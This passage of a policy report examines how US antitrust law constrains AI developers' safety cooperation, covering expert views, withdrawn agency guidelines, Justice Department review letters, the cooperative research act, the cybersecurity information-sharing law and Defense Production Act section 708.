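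In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to its panel of antitrust experts, mostly former senior officials from the two agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber published the answers without names and did not say how many experts replied. One expert warned that industries had a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation before release.

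The experts disagreed most sharply about the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*. One objected to the idea that existing law could allow as much restriction as safety requires, because agencies would then have to weigh safety against competition. This expert doubted that the decision permits such weighing and thought antitrust officials were not qualified to do it. If that is right, the experts who trust the rule of reason to handle safety cooperation are too optimistic about a slowdown, though probably not about testing or sharing information about threats.

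By then Amodei had moved towards legislation, the route the Supreme Court told the engineers to take in 1978. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could use AI to improve AI. Such a law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because developers would be following a public rule.

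### The available protections and their gaps

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on working with competitors. The agencies generally promised not to challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20% of the market, or joint research if at least three other independent efforts were under way. These promises did not cover agreements that were illegal in themselves. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because it thought they no longer reflected the case law.

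The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted them to promise not to challenge work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for guidance on standards and safety testing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

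| Route | What it offers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan | Available |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and single instead of triple damages | In force |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | Temporary; an extension passed in early 2026 ran to 30 September |
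| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence for companies that carry out an agreement sponsored by the government | In force |
| An exemption for AI safety | Whatever Congress decided to include | Not passed |

A review letter is the most practical choice for a consortium with a detailed plan. In 2020 the Justice Department told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to exchange technical information about making antibody treatments for Covid-19. The companies did not plan to share prices or limit production. SAFA could ask for a similar letter about its tests or its list of auditors. But the letter would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, and the department could change its mind. A court might find the department's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

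Members of a research consortium can reduce their antitrust liability under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. MLCommons has filed notices under the act since 2020. The act also covers standards bodies, but only if they have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. It protects the body itself, not the companies that take part. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders wrote the standards alone. The act would also do little to protect an agreement to slow development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research.

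The cybersecurity law offers stronger protection, but Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and has since extended it for only months at a time, so companies need to check that it is in force before relying on it. It also fits AI poorly. The law covers threats to computer systems, and a trick that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a virus may not be one. It also excludes conduct that breaks only a consumer product's terms of service, so it may not cover information about customers who copy a model through an ordinary account.

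Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* proposes targeted bipartisan action to help US developers work together against misuse and copying. In Lawfare, Felstead suggests that Congress either amend existing laws to protect safety work or model a new exemption on the one for cybersecurity. A narrow law of this kind would be useful for sharing incident reports and jailbreaks, and fairly easy to write because Congress could list the kinds of information it covers.

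Among existing laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to what Amodei wanted. It lets the president or an agency sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a national defence need, which can include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Much of the act needs regular renewal, but section 708, which authorizes these agreements, does not.

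The US government could try to sponsor a slowdown under section 708, although critics would probably argue that Congress never meant it to cover that. The larger obstacle is political, because the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards by themselves, whereas section 708 would have officials attend their meetings. A US waiver also would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with Article 101.
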